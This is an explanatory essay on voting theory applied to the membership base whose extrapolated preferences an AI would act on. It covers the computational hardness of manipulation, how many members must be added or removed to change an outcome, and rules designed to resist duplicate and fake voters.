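Borda's rule shows how little protection computational hardness may give. *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* (2011) proves that deciding whether two manipulators can elect a chosen candidate is NP-complete. The proof uses Permutation Sum, the problem of deciding whether two orderings of the numbers 1 to n can add up, position by position, to a given list of targets. For example, the orderings 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 add up to the targets 3, 4 and 5.

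Each created voter ranks c first and then has to give the rivals a fixed set of points in some order. Each rival can receive only so many points before it catches up with c. If there is no slack, the two voters' points must together bring every rival exactly to its limit, so choosing their rankings means solving the puzzle.

Zuckerman and colleagues use a simple greedy algorithm that creates the voters one at a time. Each voter ranks c first, then the rivals from lowest current score to highest, so the strongest rival gets no points. To find how many voters it needs, the manipulator runs the algorithm with one voter, then two, and so on until c wins.

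Suppose ten people vote on five options, and option c is last with 17 points. Each new voter gives 4 points to c and 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the other four.

| Option | Start | After 1 greedy voter | After 2 | After 3 | After 2 better-chosen voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 17 | 21 | 25 | 29 | 25 |
| w | 22 | 23 | 23 | 26 | 24 |
| x | 22 | 22 | 25 | 25 | 24 |
| y | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 24 |
| z | 19 | 22 | 23 | 25 | 23 |

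The first greedy voter leaves three rivals tied on 22 points. The second has to give 3 points to one of them, which ties that rival with c, so the algorithm needs a third voter. Two voters with the rankings c > y > x > z > w and c > z > w > y > x would have been enough. One voter would not, because w and x start with 22 points each and c would reach only 21.

Here the greedy algorithm uses one voter more than necessary, and Zuckerman and colleagues prove that for Borda's rule it never uses more than one extra. They consider the group of g rivals that the algorithm keeps in the bottom places. Each created voter gives this group 0 + 1 + … + (g − 1) points, the least that any ranking could give to g options, so no other plan with the same number of voters can leave the group with a lower average score. If some plan with k voters elects c, then c's score after k greedy voters must be above the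 group's average. In the example, the group is all four rivals, and after two voters their average is 23.75, while c has 25.

The harder part of the proof is showing that the highest score in the group of candidates stays close to the group's average, which it does because the algorithm keeps giving the most points to whichever of them is behind. One more voter then lifts c above them all. The result extends to weighted voters, where the extra voters need a combined weight at least as large as the largest weight in the original group of voters.

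*An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* (2010) describes two other greedy algorithms, based on methods for packing bins and scheduling jobs. In 99% of more than 60,000 random elections, they found what was confirmed to be the smallest number of manipulators. This is easy to confirm because the older algorithm is guaranteed to use at most one manipulator more than necessary, so a plan that uses one fewer than it does must be optimal.

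If electing an option takes a million created voters, solving the NP-complete problem exactly saves the manipulator at most one voter compared with using the greedy algorithm. The guarantee is weaker for maximin, where the greedy algorithm may need up to twice the minimum number of voters, though Zuckerman and colleagues suspected that a close variant could reduce this to one and a half times.

Under Copeland's rule, adding a voter who ranks an option first can turn that option's win into a tie, so a careless manipulator could hurt the option they meant to help. In an example from the same paper, with the options renamed, six people vote. Option c beats a and b by four votes to two and loses to d by the same margin, while a and b both beat d and tie with each other. Each pairwise win earns one point and each tie half a point, so c has 2 points, a and b have 1½ each, and d has 1. Any seventh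 voter, even one who ranks c first, breaks the tie between a and b and lifts one of them to 2 points, level with c. An eighth voter whose ranking reverses the seventh's restores c's win.

### Predicting what new members would want

The formal model assumes the chair knows everyone's preferences, but a manipulator of an extrapolation base has to predict what new members would want on reflection. NP-completeness describes the difficulty of searching through selections of voters and has no bearing on how hard this prediction is. Even with one option to promote and one person to add, the manipulator would still have to work out where that person's reflection would lead.

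Random mistakes would force the manipulator to create more voters. Suppose there are two options, c is a million votes behind, and each created voter supports c with probability 0.9. Each adds 0.8 votes to c's margin on average, so the manipulator needs about 1.25 million of them instead of a million and one. At a probability of 0.6 it needs about 5 million, and at 0.5 or below no number is likely to be enough.

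Systematic mistakes are more serious. If people created to want c tend to stop wanting it on reflection, creating more of them makes things worse for the manipulator. This would be real protection, but it depends on how extrapolation treats implanted desires, not on the voting rule.

The manipulator may also be able to test a mind it has designed. If it can run the AI's extrapolation procedure on one such mind and that mind ranks c first, it can make many more of the same kind. With eight billion members in the base, one test takes roughly one eight-billionth of the computation the AI will use on everybody. Testing a pool of existing beings takes more, because each has to be extrapolated separately. A defender might therefore gain more by preventing others from running the extrapolation procedure than by choosing a resistant voting rule.

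A manipulator could also know everyone's preferences but be unsure whose will count. Wojtas, Magiera and colleagues study this case in *Possible Winners in Noisy Elections* (2018). Suppose c and d are tied under plurality, and two supporters of each might still join. Either one or two of these four will join, with equal probability, and every group of a given size is equally likely. If one joins, c wins in two cases out of four. If two join, c wins outright only when both are its supporters, one case out of six. The overall chance is ½ × ½ + ½ × ⅙ = ⅓.

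Calculating such a probability requires counting the successful groups instead of just finding one. Under 2-approval, finding one is easy, but Wojtas and colleagues prove that counting them all is complete for #P, the class of counting versions of NP problems. Under plurality, counting is easy too.

This hardness applies to exact counts, but a manipulator usually needs only an estimate. If it draws 10,000 groups at random and checks who wins in each, its estimate will usually be within a percentage point of the true probability. Sampling is poor at measuring tiny chances of success, but a manipulator has little reason to measure those precisely.

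### Members who arrive one at a time

The membership of an extrapolation base changes every day, so a manipulator may have to act before it knows who else will join. *Online Voter Control in Sequential Elections* (Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Rothe, 2012) illustrates the problem with a dishonest dean who collects paper ballots around a room. She reads each ballot as she receives it and can pocket a limited number, but she has to decide about each one before she sees the next.

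The problem is to decide whether the chair can act now, and keep acting later, so that she is certain to reach her goal whatever the remaining voters do. Her choices alternate with other people's votes, so the problem resembles deciding whether a chess player can force a win. For some voting rules it is PSPACE-complete, even with only two candidates. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains all of NP. If the number of additions or deletions is bounded by a constant, the problem drops to coNP, the class of problems for which a "no" answer can be checked quickly.

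The voting rules that reach PSPACE are artificial. In the proof, the first candidate's name encodes a logical formula, and everyone wins if the voters' names and ballots make the formula true. Hemaspaandra and colleagues built such rules to find out how hard online control can be, and they leave open whether it is as hard under any natural rule.

Under plurality, online control by adding or deleting voters is computationally easy. The chair assumes that every remaining voter will support the strongest rival, d. If the chair's candidate, c, leads d by 12 votes and 20 people have yet to vote, d could finish eight ahead. If the chair can still delete nine of those voters, c is guaranteed to win, because d can then gain at most 11 votes.

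The guarantee is a high standard, and a manipulator might settle for a 99% chance of success. If the AI extrapolates the base on a fixed date, the manipulator can also wait until just before then, when few later arrivals can upset its plan. An unpredictable date would reduce this advantage.

### Rivals who respond

Other parties may act to get a different result. Fitzsimmons and colleagues consider a chair who adds or deletes voters while a coalition of opponents chooses its ballots to stop him.

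The result can depend on who goes last. Suppose options a, b and c have 10 points each under Borda's rule, and the chair only needs c to be among the winners. He may add one voter from a pool that includes both c > a > b and c > b > a, and an opponent casts one ballot. If the opponent votes first with a > b > c, the chair adds a voter with c > b > a, and all three options tie on 12. If the chair has to add that voter first, the opponent votes b > a > c, and b beats c by 13 points to 12.

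The order of moves also affects the complexity of the problem. In ordinary control, the question is whether the chair has a successful move. If the chair goes first, it is whether he has a move that no reply can defeat. If his opponents go first, it is whether he has an answer to everything they might do. For adding voters, these questions can be complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, whose first level consists of NP and coNP. Deleting voters is somewhat easier when the chair goes first. Some kinds of control by dividing voters into two preliminary elections reach the third level.

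As with online control, the rules that reach these levels are artificial. For plurality, approval and Condorcet voting, Fitzsimmons and colleagues prove that every type of control that is easy without opponents stays easy with them. Under approval voting, the obvious best ballot for opponents who want to stop c is to approve of everyone else, and under Condorcet voting it is to rank c last, whatever the chair does. Under Borda's rule, they must also decide which rival to favour, as in the example. For one Borda problem, Fitzsimmons and colleagues show that competition increases the complexity unless NP and coNP are equal.

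Rivals are an obstacle to a manipulator, but mostly for reasons that these classes don't capture. If two manipulators are creating voters for their own favourites, the one who can create more or act last will probably win.

### Rules that are hard for the AI too

A defender might try to raise the difficulty by choosing a rule whose winner is itself hard to find, such as Dodgson's rule, which counts swaps on the ballots, or Kemeny's rule. Kemeny's rule finds the ranking of all the options with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the voters and elects the option at the top.

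In the election where three people rank A > B > C and two rank B > C > A, the ranking A > B > C has four disagreements with the voters, two over A and B and two over A and C. Every other ranking has at least five, so A wins. With three options there are only six possible rankings, but with 20 there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Good algorithms avoid checking them all, but finding a Kemeny winner is NP-hard in general.

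In cryptography, the legitimate user has a key that makes his task easy while the attacker's stays hard. The AI has no such key, so it faces the same worst cases as everyone else when it looks for the winner among the actual members. If it uses an approximation instead, the approximation is the real voting rule, and the manipulator only has to find an attack on that. Outsiders would also find the result hard to audit, because they could count the disagreements of the AI's chosen ranking but would have no known quick way to confirm that no other ranking has fewer.

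The extra difficulty also wouldn't stop a manipulator who can create voters. Dodgson's and Kemeny's rules both elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. The manipulator can therefore create enough voters who rank c first for c to beat every rival head to head, without calculating a Dodgson or Kemeny score. The AI would face its hardest calculations in elections without a Condorcet winner, including those that nobody has tried to rig.

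## How many members must be added or removed

Once a manipulator has worked out the best attack, carrying it out may take one new member or many billions, depending on the voting rule and how the existing members are divided.

### Why unlimited entry defeats most rules

Few reasonable rules are immune to adding voters, because most satisfy a condition that *Axiomatic Characterization of Committee Scoring Rules* (2016) describes as a "large enough majority always gets its choice". Myerson (1995), in *Axiomatic derivation of scoring rules without the ordering assumption*, calls this condition overwhelming majority. Smith (1973) and Young (1975) had used it under the names "Archimedean" and "continuity".

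More exactly, let α and β be any two groups of voters. There must be some number N such that, whenever more than N copies of α vote together with one copy of β, every winner is also a winner when α votes alone. The condition assumes that the outcome depends only on how many people cast each ballot.

The proof that such a rule is not immune is short:

1. Let β be the current members of the base, and let c be the option that the manipulator wants.
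2. Find a group α that would elect c outright if nobody else voted. Under Borda's rule, one person who ranks c first is enough.
3. Add more than N copies of α. Every winner must now be a winner of α alone, and c is the only one.

Under some rules, α must contain more than one person. With 13 options under 1-veto, it needs 12 people, each vetoing a different rival, and every set of 12 newcomers gains c only one point on each rival. Myerson proves that a suitable group exists for every option if the rule also treats options alike, satisfies reinforcement, and doesn't always declare all the options tied. Reinforcement means that an option that wins in two separate districts also wins when they merge.

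Myerson shows that only scoring rules, in a broad sense that includes approval voting, satisfy all three conditions. Smith and Young had already proved a similar result for ranked ballots (see *Consistent Approval-Based Multi-Winner Rules*, 2017). But the argument against immunity needs much weaker conditions. Copeland's rule, for example, fails the overwhelming majority condition because, as in the earlier six-voter example, one extra voter can change the result no matter how many copies of the original electorate vote. It still isn't immune, because step 3 only has to work for one group that elects c, and enough people who rank c first will always outvote everyone else.

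A designer can keep newcomers from taking over by giving them less weight, not counting how many people share a view, or closing the base to new members.

For example, existing members might keep 90% of the total weight while all newcomers share the other 10%. No number of newcomers could then pass a proposal by majority vote if every existing member opposed it. They could still pass one with 45% support among the existing members, since 0.9 × 45% + 10% is 50.5%. A child born after the cut-off would also count for less than their parents, and for less still as more children were born.

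If an AI acts only when nobody objects, nobody can get a contested proposal passed by adding supporters, even a million of them. But one new member who objects can block any proposal. The number of voters also matters less under rules designed to ignore duplicates.

Closing the base on a fixed date excludes everyone who arrives later, including people nobody created to influence the result. A manipulator who knows the date can add members before it, and closing the base does not prevent deletion. But unlimited deletion is weaker than unlimited addition. If every member prefers d to c, deleting members cannot make c the sole winner under plurality, Borda's rule or Condorcet voting.

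### Typical numbers in a large electorate

The proof says that some number of newcomers is enough, but not how many. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, estimates the number for randomly generated elections. The theorem assumes that

- the number of options stays fixed while the number of voters, n, grows;
- each vote is an independent draw from the same probability distribution;
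- if the chair adds voters, the pool also contains n people, whose votes are independent draws from a distribution that may be different;
- the rule is an "integer generalized scoring rule".

A rule of this kind turns each ballot into a list of whole numbers, adds up the lists, and picks the winner using only the order of the totals. Under plurality, the list has one number for each option. Under the single transferable vote, it records the voter's top remaining choice after every possible set of eliminations. Approval voting and the Borda, Bucklin, Copeland and maximin rules also fit the definition.

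When the number of voters, n, is large, the smallest number of votes the chair must add or delete is almost certain to be zero, of order √n, of order n, or infinite. It is zero if the chair's goal is already met and infinite if no number would be enough. "Of order √n" means between √n/β and β√n for some β that does not depend on n. For eight billion voters, √n is about 89,000.

Majority rule with two options shows where these sizes come from. If each voter is equally likely to prefer a or b, the winner's lead is typically around √n, just as the numbers of heads and tails in n coin tosses usually differ by about that much. If each voter prefers a with probability 51%, a's expected lead is 2% of n, or 160 million votes, and chance moves it up or down by only about 89,000. With more options and more complicated rules, the differences between totals are still either around √n or proportional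 to n. Each added or deleted vote changes a difference by a limited amount, so the number of votes the chair must add or delete also comes in these two sizes.

For an extrapolation base, the number of members that must be added or removed seems more likely to be of order n than of order √n. Order √n requires an almost perfect balance between a and b: if each member prefers a with probability 50.001%, a's expected lead is 160,000. Extrapolated volitions also wouldn't be independent, because people share a biology and much of their history, and on reflection many would presumably find the same arguments persuasive. If one argument moves one member in a hundred from a to b, the lead changes by 160 million votes. A near-perfect balance is most plausible when the options are so similar that members have little reason to prefer either, and the stakes are then usually low.

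Xia notes that the theorem doesn't establish how large n has to be or which of the four cases is most common. He still counts it as evidence against relying on computational hardness, because it gives a manipulator a rough idea of the size of the attack without any computation or even seeing the votes.

Under some voting rules, the number of voters a manipulator must add can fit none of the four sizes. Under the γ-majority rule, which Xia gives as a counterexample, b beats a only if it leads by at least n^γ votes, for some γ between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.75 and eight billion voters, b needs a lead of about 27 million. In an evenly balanced electorate, a manipulator would have to add roughly 27 million supporters of b, which is far more than √n but far less than n. The rule treats all voters alike, but its results can change when every voter is copied the same number of times. With 100 voters,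 b needs a lead of 32, so a lead of 30 is not enough. If each voter is replaced by three copies, b leads by 90 and needs only 73.

*The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2022) analyzes how likely a chair is to be able to achieve a goal that is not already met by adding or deleting up to B votes. Under most common rules, with n voters and all rankings equally likely, this chance is of order B/√n until B reaches about √n, after which it no longer depends much on B. The added votes may contain any ranking, so the result applies directly to created voters.

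When two options are evenly matched, there is about a 0.45% chance that 1,000 created voters could turn a defeat into a victory. The chance rises to about 34% with 89,000 created voters and about 48% with 180,000. It cannot exceed 50%, because the manipulator's option is already winning half the time.

These low chances depend on the votes being random. Xia finds that if an adversary can first alter a fixed fraction of the votes, however small, the chance of a successful attack need not shrink as the electorate grows. But the chance can be much lower for an unpopular option. When voters misreport their preferences to elect the option in last place under a scoring rule, the chance is of order (B/√n)^(m − 1) for m options. With five options and B equal to a tenth of √n, that is of order one in 10,000 instead of one in ten.

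### Supermajorities

An AI might act on a proposal only if a large majority supports it. This rule models CEV more closely than a simple majority does, because CEV depends on agreement among humanity's extrapolated volitions.

Suppose the base has n members, of whom s support a proposal and the rest oppose it. The proposal passes if the share of supporters is at least q. If we define the proposal's surplus as s − qn, it passes when the surplus is zero or more. The four possible changes to the membership affect the surplus as follows.

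| Change | Effect on the surplus |
|---|---|
| Add a supporter | rises by 1 − q |
| Delete an opponent | rises by q |
| Add an opponent | falls by q |
| Delete a supporter | falls by 1 − q |

If the proposal is short of the threshold, the manipulator can pass it by adding (qn − s)/(1 − q) supporters or by deleting (qn − s)/q opponents. If it has enough support, the manipulator can block it by adding just over (s − qn)/q opponents or deleting just over (s − qn)/(1 − q) supporters.

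With a threshold of 90% and a base of eight billion, a proposal with 60% support has 4.8 billion supporters and needs 7.2 billion, so its surplus is −2.4 billion. Passing it requires adding 24 billion supporters, three times the existing population, or deleting 2.67 billion of the 3.2 billion opponents. A proposal with 95% support has a surplus of 0.4 billion. Blocking it requires deleting four billion supporters or adding only 0.44 billion opponents.

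The next table gives the same calculations for other thresholds, in billions of people.

| Threshold | Pass 60% support by adding supporters | Pass 60% support by deleting opponents | Block 95% support by adding opponents | Block 95% support by deleting supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | already passes | already passes | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 2/3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 3/4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 6.4 |
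| 9/10 | 24 | 2.7 | 0.44 | 4.0 |

A high threshold is a good defence against someone who wants to push a proposal through by creating supporters, but a much weaker one against someone willing to kill or disqualify opponents. Raising the threshold from two thirds to nine tenths multiplies the necessary additions by 15 but the necessary deletions by only about three. A high threshold also helps anyone who wants to stop the AI from acting, because at nine tenths each new opponent cancels the effect of nine new supporters. If the AI required unanimity, a single opponent, new or existing, could block any proposal, however many supporters were added.

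The asymmetry grows if the manipulator can't be sure what new members will want on reflection. If a created member supports the proposal with probability r, the surplus changes by r − q on average. With a threshold of 90%, members who are 95% likely to support the first proposal add only 0.05 each on average, so passing it would take about 48 billion of them. Members who are 90% likely or less to support it add nothing. Members can be much less reliable and still block a proposal. If only half of the new members oppose the second proposal, each still lowers the surplus by 0.4 on average, so a little over one billion of them are enough.

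A blocker may not need to choose anyone's preferences, since adding any large group in which support is below 90% lowers the overall percentage. If the AI requires 90% of all members, rather than 90% of those with an opinion, newcomers who don't care about a proposal also count against it.

For a proposal at a given distance from the threshold, a simple majority maximises the number of new members needed for the easier kind of addition, whether that is adding supporters to pass the proposal or adding opponents to block it. That number is two for each vote of shortfall or surplus. But someone who thinks that a wrong action by the AI would be far worse than no action should still prefer a high threshold, and accept that the AI will be easier to paralyse.

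### Random dictatorship

Under a fixed threshold, adding or removing a few members can change the result completely when the vote is close, but has no effect when it isn't. Random dictatorship removes this all-or-nothing effect. The AI picks one member at random, each with an equal chance, and carries out that member's first choice.

If a manipulator adds k members who want c to a base of n, the chance that the AI picks one of them is k/(n + k). If s of the existing members also want c, its total chance rises from s/n to (s + k)/(n + k). For a base of eight billion, the newcomers buy these chances:

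| Members added | Chance that the AI picks one of them |
|---|---|
| 89,000 | about 1 in 90,000 |
| 80 million | 1% |
| 0.44 billion | 5% |
| 8 billion | 50% |
| 24 billion | 75% |

Adding 89,000 newcomers could often swing an evenly balanced majority vote, but it gains them almost nothing here. Even 24 billion newcomers cannot guarantee that c wins as long as one existing member wants something else.

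The drawback of random dictatorship is that it gives every faction a chance to decide the outcome, including those a majority would always stop. If 8,000 of eight billion members want a catastrophe, the AI brings it about with probability one in a million. A manipulator with few resources may also prefer random dictatorship, because there is no minimum size for a useful attack. Creating one member gives the manipulator a chance of about one in eight billion, which could be worth having if the winner decides the whole future and minds take few resources to make. The random draw would need protection too, since somebody who could rig it would not have to add anyone.

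Deletion also works gradually. If 60% of the base wants c, deleting 2.67 billion people who want something else raises c's chance to 90%.

### When added supporters hurt their own side

A rule satisfies participation if joining an election never gives a voter a worse result, by their own ranking, than staying away. Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams found that the single transferable vote fails this test and called the failure the no-show paradox. In 1988 Hervé Moulin proved that, with at least four options and 25 voters, every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one violates participation. In *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016), Brandt, Geist and Peters showed that 12 voters are enough.

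Maximin gives a small example. Six people vote on four options:

- one ranks them a > b > d > c;
- one ranks them d > c > a > b;
- two rank them b > d > c > a;
- two rank them c > a > b > d.

The table gives each option's maximin score, its support in its worst head-to-head contest, before and after the manipulator adds a seventh voter.

| Option | Six voters | Add a > b > c > d | Add d > c > b > a |
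|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| c | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Options b and c start out tied. If the tie-breaking rule favours b, a newcomer who ranks a > b > c > d makes c win instead, even though the newcomer prefers b to c. Option b's score stays the same because b does worst against a, and the newcomer also prefers a to b. Option c gains a point because it does worst against d, and the newcomer prefers c to d. If the tie-breaking rule favours c, a newcomer who ranks d > c > b > a makes b win, even though the newcomer prefers c to b. The paradox is therefore possible whichever way the rule breaks the tie.

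The same example works as an attack by deletion. If ties go to b, a manipulator can make b win the first seven-voter election by deleting the newcomer, even though the newcomer prefers b to the current winner.

Brandt and colleagues found the bound of 12 voters using a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. For four options and up to 11 voters, the program produced a rule that elects every Condorcet winner and avoids the paradox. The rule is a table of about 1.2 million patterns of head-to-head results, and it picks a maximin winner in 99.8% of them. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) cites Moulin's proof that, with only three options, maximin with a fixed tie-breaking order satisfies participation for any number of voters.

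A manipulator who chooses voters from a fixed pool could run into this paradox, because the pool may not contain anyone who ranks b first. Someone who can create voters would normally make them rank b first, so a weaker condition is relevant. Holliday and Pacuit (2021) argue in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting* that the participation condition is too strong, since a voter who ranks a above b is not clearly helping b. They prefer positive involvement, which requires only that a winning option still win when a voter who ranks it first joins the election.

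Maximin satisfies positive involvement. A new voter who ranks c first gives c one more vote in every contest, so c's worst result improves by one, and no rival's worst result can improve by more. The method introduced in *Split Cycle* (2020) also satisfies positive involvement and elects every Condorcet winner.

Copeland's rule violates it. In the earlier six-voter example, adding a supporter of c only turned c's win into a tie, but with more options c can lose outright. Suppose an even number of people vote on six options, with half a point for a tie. Option c beats three rivals and loses to two, so it wins with 3 points. Option a, one of the rivals c beats, has one win and three ties, for 2½ points. A newcomer who ranks c first and a second breaks all three ties in a's favour. Option a now has 4 points and c still has 3, so c loses.

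Simulations by Felix Brandt and co-authors, which Holliday and Pacuit cite, found violations of participation in fewer than 4% of elections with four options, except under Copeland's rule. Violations became much more common as the number of options grew. Holliday and Pacuit think such low figures can mislead, because most single voters have no effect on the result. They compare how often violations occur with how often a new voter makes any option lose, and find that under some rules a large part of a voter's influence works against that voter's favourite.

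None of this would much hinder a manipulator who knows everyone's preferences, since they can check the result before adding anybody. The paradox also disappears in a large enough attack, because once a majority of the base ranks c first, c is the Condorcet winner. It would be more of a problem for honest newcomers, who could make the AI's choice worse by their own standards just by joining. That is awkward for a procedure meant to act on what its members want.

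Scoring rules avoid the paradox because a newcomer never gives more points to an option they like less. Random dictatorship also avoids it, because a newcomer only adds to the chance of their own first choice. But Brandt and colleagues prove that with four or more options and 12 or more voters, a rule that must elect a Condorcet winner with certainty cannot guarantee that joining never lowers a voter's chance of getting one of their preferred options, even if the rule can otherwise use a lottery.

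## Voting rules designed to withstand duplicate and fake voters

A designer can choose a voting rule under which extra votes achieve little or nothing, instead of relying on attacks being hard to work out. Most researchers who study such rules have online polls in mind, where one person can open many accounts. A fake or duplicate identity that votes as a separate person is called a sybil.

### Rules under which a second vote never helps

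A voting rule is false-name-proof if no voter ever gains by casting more than one vote, whatever the other voters do. Majority rule is not false-name-proof. If ten people vote for A and nine for B, any one of B's supporters can make B win by voting three times. Random dictatorship also fails, because casting a second vote raises the chance that one of that voter's ballots is drawn.

In *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, Conitzer (2007) calls a rule anonymity-proof if it is false-name-proof and satisfies participation, which means that nobody does better by staying away. The paper identifies every anonymity-proof rule that is also neutral, meaning that it treats all the options alike, and includes rules that use chance.

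With two options, A and B, the anonymity-proof neutral rule that responds most to the votes picks the option everyone votes for, and a fair coin decides if voters disagree. This follows from conditions in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008). Let P(x, y) be the chance that A wins when x people vote for A and y vote for B.

1. By participation, one more vote for A never lowers A's chance.
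2. If A already has a supporter, one more vote for A can't raise A's chance either, because that supporter could have cast it under a false name. So once A has one vote, further votes for A change nothing.
3. The same holds for B. Whenever both options have at least one vote, P(x, y) therefore equals P(1, 1).
4. A neutral rule must set P(1, 1) at one half.

The only remaining case is a unanimous vote. The chance that the unanimous choice wins can't depend on how many people vote, and participation requires it to be at least one half. Under the most responsive rule, the unanimous choice always wins.

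If 99 people want A and one wants B, this rule decides by coin toss. On average, 50 of the 100 get what they want, compared with 99 under majority rule. Random dictatorship would give A a 99% chance. In a base of eight billion people, almost any proposal would have at least one opponent, so the AI would decide nearly everything by coin toss.

False-name-proofness also doesn't prevent every gain from adding members. If every member wants A, a manipulator who adds one member who wants B raises B's chance from zero to 50%. The rule only ensures that adding a second such member doesn't raise it further.

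Conitzer proves that, with more than two options, every anonymity-proof neutral rule picks an option at random with some fixed probability, which may be zero, and otherwise draws two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a coin flip decides between them. An option that everybody ranks first can therefore lose, because the rule may not draw it. With m options, its chance of winning is at most 2/m, which is two in three for three options and 2% for a hundred.

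Removing chance from the voting rule doesn't help. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) studies rules that always pick a single winner without a lottery, and weakens false-name-proofness to cover only voters who cast the same ballot several times. Suppose a duplicate of an existing voter joins the election. False-name-proofness implies that the result gets no better for the original voter, and participation implies that it gets no worse for the duplicate. Since both have the same strict ranking, the result must stay the same. The winner therefore depends only on which rankings occur, not on how many people hold them.

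Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that no such rule is neutral. For example, with two options and two voters, one preferring A and the other B, swapping the names of the options produces the same pair of ballots. A neutral rule would have to change the winner even though the ballots are the same.

A designer can avoid this result by favouring one option. For example, an AI could keep the status quo unless everyone wants a change. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a similar approach by Fioravanti and Massó for choosing any combination of items from a list. Each item passes either if at least one person votes for it or only if everyone does. This works when preferences are separable, meaning that whether a voter wants an item doesn't depend on which other items are chosen.

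Preferences often aren't separable. In one of the paper's examples, a member of a hiring committee would happily hire either of two professors but thinks the department would be chaos with both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that if even one non-separable ranking is allowed, no rule can satisfy both false-name-proofness and participation while also letting every combination win, treating all items alike, and depending only on each voter's favourite combination. An AI choosing among large plans for the future would probably face many such interactions between items.

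### When extra votes have a price

The coin toss is necessary only if extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer suppose that each voter gets one free vote and pays c for each extra one, on a scale where getting their preferred option is worth 1 to them. A rule can then let each vote raise an option's chance of winning by up to c, since an extra vote would cost at least as much as it was worth.

The best such rule for two options still elects a unanimous choice. Otherwise, if A leads B by d votes, A wins with probability ½ + c·d, or with certainty once this reaches 1. If c is 0.01, a lead of 50 votes guarantees a win, so A is certain to win the 99-to-1 vote. If c is 0.001, A's chance of winning that vote is only about 60%. If c is at least ½, the rule is majority rule.

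Wagman and Conitzer prove that if people's preferences are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that this rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. The rule uses chance only when the lead is less than 1/(2c), which is rare in a large electorate. Costs may differ between people if the designer knows a minimum that applies to everyone. Wagman and Conitzer (2014) later allow arbitrary costs, still with two options.

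For an extrapolation base, c would be the cost of adding one member divided by the manipulator's gain from winning, which could be enormous. Suppose 51% of eight billion members want A, a lead of 160 million. A is certain to win only if c is at least about one in 320 million. If c is one in a trillion, A's chance of winning is 50.016%, so the AI would be choosing almost at random. Cheaper ways of making minds would lower c further, and a designer who overestimated c would leave the rule open to attack.

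Supporters can also share the cost of an extra vote. Suppose that cost, c, is 0.15 and the vote is tied at two each. One more vote for A would raise A's chance of winning by 0.15, which is worth 0.15 to each of A's two supporters. If they split the cost, each pays 0.075 for a benefit of 0.15.

To prevent this, a rule must give each successive vote less weight. When A has k supporters, one more vote may add at most c/k to A's chance of winning. If c is 0.01, A's chance in the vote of 99 to 1 falls from certainty to about 55%. In a large electorate, A's chance exceeds one half by about c times the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to its rival's. If c is 0.1, an option with twice as many votes as its rival wins only about 57% of the time, however many people vote.

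Wagman and Conitzer also found the best rule for three options when supporters don't share costs, assuming that each voter cares only whether their favourite wins and that every option gets at least one vote. They could not extend this result to four or more options, and for those they give only upper bounds and a way to compute good rules case by case.

### Options on a line

When preferences are single-peaked, a voting rule can be false-name-proof without charging for votes. Choosing the median voter's favourite does not achieve this, however. Suppose three people are deciding how many years a change should take, and they want 10, 20 and 30. The median is 20. If the first person votes three times, the votes become 10, 10, 10, 20 and 30, and the median falls to 10.

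*False-name-proof Mechanism Design without Money* (Todo, Iwasaki and Yokoo, 2011) describes a rule that withstands duplicate and fake voters. The designer fixes a point α in advance. If α lies between the lowest and highest votes, α wins. Otherwise the vote closest to α wins. With votes of 10, 20 and 30, the result is 15 if α is 15, and 30 if α is 50.

Suppose α is 50. The person who wants 10 can change the result only by casting a vote above 30, which would move the result further from 10. Casting many votes at 10 does nothing, because the rule depends only on the lowest and highest votes. Todo and colleagues prove that every false-name-proof rule has this form if it uses no lottery, treats all voters alike and is efficient, meaning that it never picks a point when another would be better for somebody and worse for nobody.

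The rule also limits what created voters can do. New members can widen the range of votes but never narrow it, so they can only move the result towards α. With α at 50, adding somebody who wants 40 changes the result from 30 to 40, but no number of new members can bring it below 30. If α is the most cautious option, a manipulator who adds members can make the AI more cautious but never less cautious. Deleting members can only move the result away from α. For example, removing the person who wants 30 from the original group changes the result from 30 to 20.

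As before, the drawback is that the rule ignores how many people want each outcome. If 99 people want 10 years, one wants 50, and α is 50, the result is 50.

The method doesn't extend far beyond a line. *False-Name-Proof Facility Location* (2019) considers options arranged as points on a network, with voters preferring nearer points. Rules that are both false-name-proof and efficient exist on trees and on rings of fewer than six points, but not on larger rings. On grids, they exist only when the grid has two dimensions and at most two points along one of them. Two issues with three settings each already form too large a grid, so this approach suits single narrow questions better than the choice of an overall plan.

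### Requiring a larger majority for change

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some sybils will get through and ask how much harm they can do. They note that a sybil attack resembles control by adding voters, with the chair's additions limited to a fraction of the electorate. Their method needs an upper limit σ on the share of sybils among all voters, and it always includes the status quo as an option. For a single proposal, they want the rule to have two properties:

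- **Safety:** the proposal passes only if a majority of the genuine voters support it.
- **Liveness:** if enough genuine voters support the proposal, it passes however the sybils vote.

The worst case for safety is that every sybil votes for the proposal. The sybils then provide a share σ of all votes. Genuine voters make up 1 − σ of the total, so half of them provide (1 − σ)/2. A safe rule must demand more than these two shares together:

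σ + (1 − σ)/2 = ½ + σ/2.

The worst case for liveness is that every sybil votes against the proposal. Even if all the genuine voters support it, its share of the vote is only 1 − σ, which exceeds ½ + σ/2 only if σ is less than one third.

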